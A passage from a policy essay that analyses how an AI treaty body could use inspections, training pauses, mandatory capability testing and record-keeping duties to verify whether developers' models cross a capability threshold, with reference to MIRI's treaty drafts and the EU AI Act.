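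These figures hold only if the inspectors get in. A firm that has withheld its logs may also refuse to admit inspectors, leaving the body to choose among the other three responses. A pause is more useful here than the table suggests, because the body could make it last until Firm A accepts a supervised test. An innocent firm could end the pause within days by taking the test. A firm over the threshold would have to take a test it expected to fail or leave its chips idle, so refusing would no longer give it time to finish training.

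Governments can already stop AI models suddenly. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. Fewer people would notice the treaty's pause, because it would affect a model still in training rather than models already in use. At the chip rent assumed earlier, an 18-day pause would cost Firm A about $86 million. That is a lot to pay for a mistaken suspicion, but it is less than 1% of the $10 billion that a halt was assumed to cost.

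A pause could become a halt without anyone having to prove anything. Article IV of MIRI's drafts lets the body pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" until the body considers the run safe, with no time limit. A treaty could instead make each pause expire after two weeks unless the body had offered a suitable test and Firm A had refused it. If its own inspectors were not ready by then, the body would lose its power to keep the run paused.

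### Rivals that fish for secrets

If a refusal can lead to a pause, a state can use requests for information to harm rival developers. State B might accuse Firm A without much evidence, in the hope that Firm A would either reveal something useful to State B's developers or lose two weeks of training.

MIRI's drafts contain several protections against this. An inspection needs credible information and the Executive Council's approval, and a state can face at most 20 a year. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. This last rule protects secrets, but State A could misuse it by rejecting successive inspectors, so the body would need lists of inspectors both sides had accepted in advance. Twenty inspections a year are also a considerable risk for a firm if most of them concern its own sites. At the 2 per cent leak risk per inspection assumed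 earlier, the chance of at least one serious leak across all 20 is 33 per cent.

The drafts differ most on who sees the results. The agency in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would not share information about a declared training run unless it decided that the run violated the treaty. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If Firm A were French, an honest answer to an inspector could therefore reach its biggest competitors' governments. Many innocent firms would refuse on those terms. If their refusal rate rose from 10 to 60 per cent, the probability of a crossing after a refusal would drop from 69 back to 27 per cent. The two governments would then learn much less from a refusal, although they would get more information from the firms that cooperated.

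The same plan requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own developers. If one did, Firm A would have nothing to refuse, and the body could not draw an inference from a refusal. The agency draft avoids this by letting a majority of its 15-member council approve an inspection.

A treaty could also discourage unfounded accusations. State B might have to show its evidence to an independent expert before the body sent any request to Firm A, and pay for Firm A's lost computing time if the expert later found that State B had acted in bad faith. The body should be free to choose the test itself, so that State B could not design one to reveal information its own developers wanted.

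### Firms that avoid testing

A developer that expects the body to ask for its test results can protect itself by not running the tests, since the body can infer nothing from results that don't exist. Suppose Firm A and the body both think there is a 20 per cent chance that the firm's new model is over the threshold, and the firm expects a halt to cost it $10 billion. If it tests the model and reports honestly, its expected loss is $2 billion. If it doesn't test, it has nothing to withhold, and the body's estimate stays at 20 per cent, below the 30 per cent bar for a halt, so training continues.

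The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell described the same problem for consumer products in 2012. If firms already know about a product's risks, forcing them to disclose what they know gives buyers better information. But firms may investigate more under a voluntary rule, because they can keep quiet about bad results. If Firm A stops testing its AI for dangerous abilities, the body will lack evidence and, worse, the firm's own staff will not know when they need stronger safeguards.

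The obvious remedy is a duty to test. The treaty could list the tests, require developers to run them each time the computation spent on a model doubles, and make developers keep the raw logs for several years. A developer that said it had never run a test would then be admitting a breach. The EU's AI Act offers some precedent. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

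A developer could meet a duty to test by running a poor test, so the treaty would have to specify how much computing time and effort each test needs, and revise those rules as methods improve. Small developers might struggle with the cost, so the duty could apply only above a set amount of computation, as a licence requirement would.

A duty to keep records can also be too broad. If the treaty required Firm A to preserve every message about a model's abilities, engineers would discuss their worries in person instead. The duty should probably cover the logs of the listed tests but not informal discussion. The body would depend on whistleblowers to learn what people say in person. MIRI's drafts would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void any contract term that forbids reporting a violation, and offer them and their families asylum.

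The body could also run the tests itself. Under Article IV of MIRI's drafts, it may ask for copies of a model during and after a supervised run. Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the agency require evaluations, which its own officials would conduct at its facilities or in monitored data centres. Those tests are meant for deciding whether the treaty's limits need to change. A treaty with a capability threshold would have to let the body use the same results to judge whether a particular model has crossed it.

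Under this arrangement, Firm A could avoid running its own tests but still face the body's tests. It might refuse to hand over the model or to let officials test it on the premises. But it could no longer say that the result did not exist or that the body was asking for too many files.
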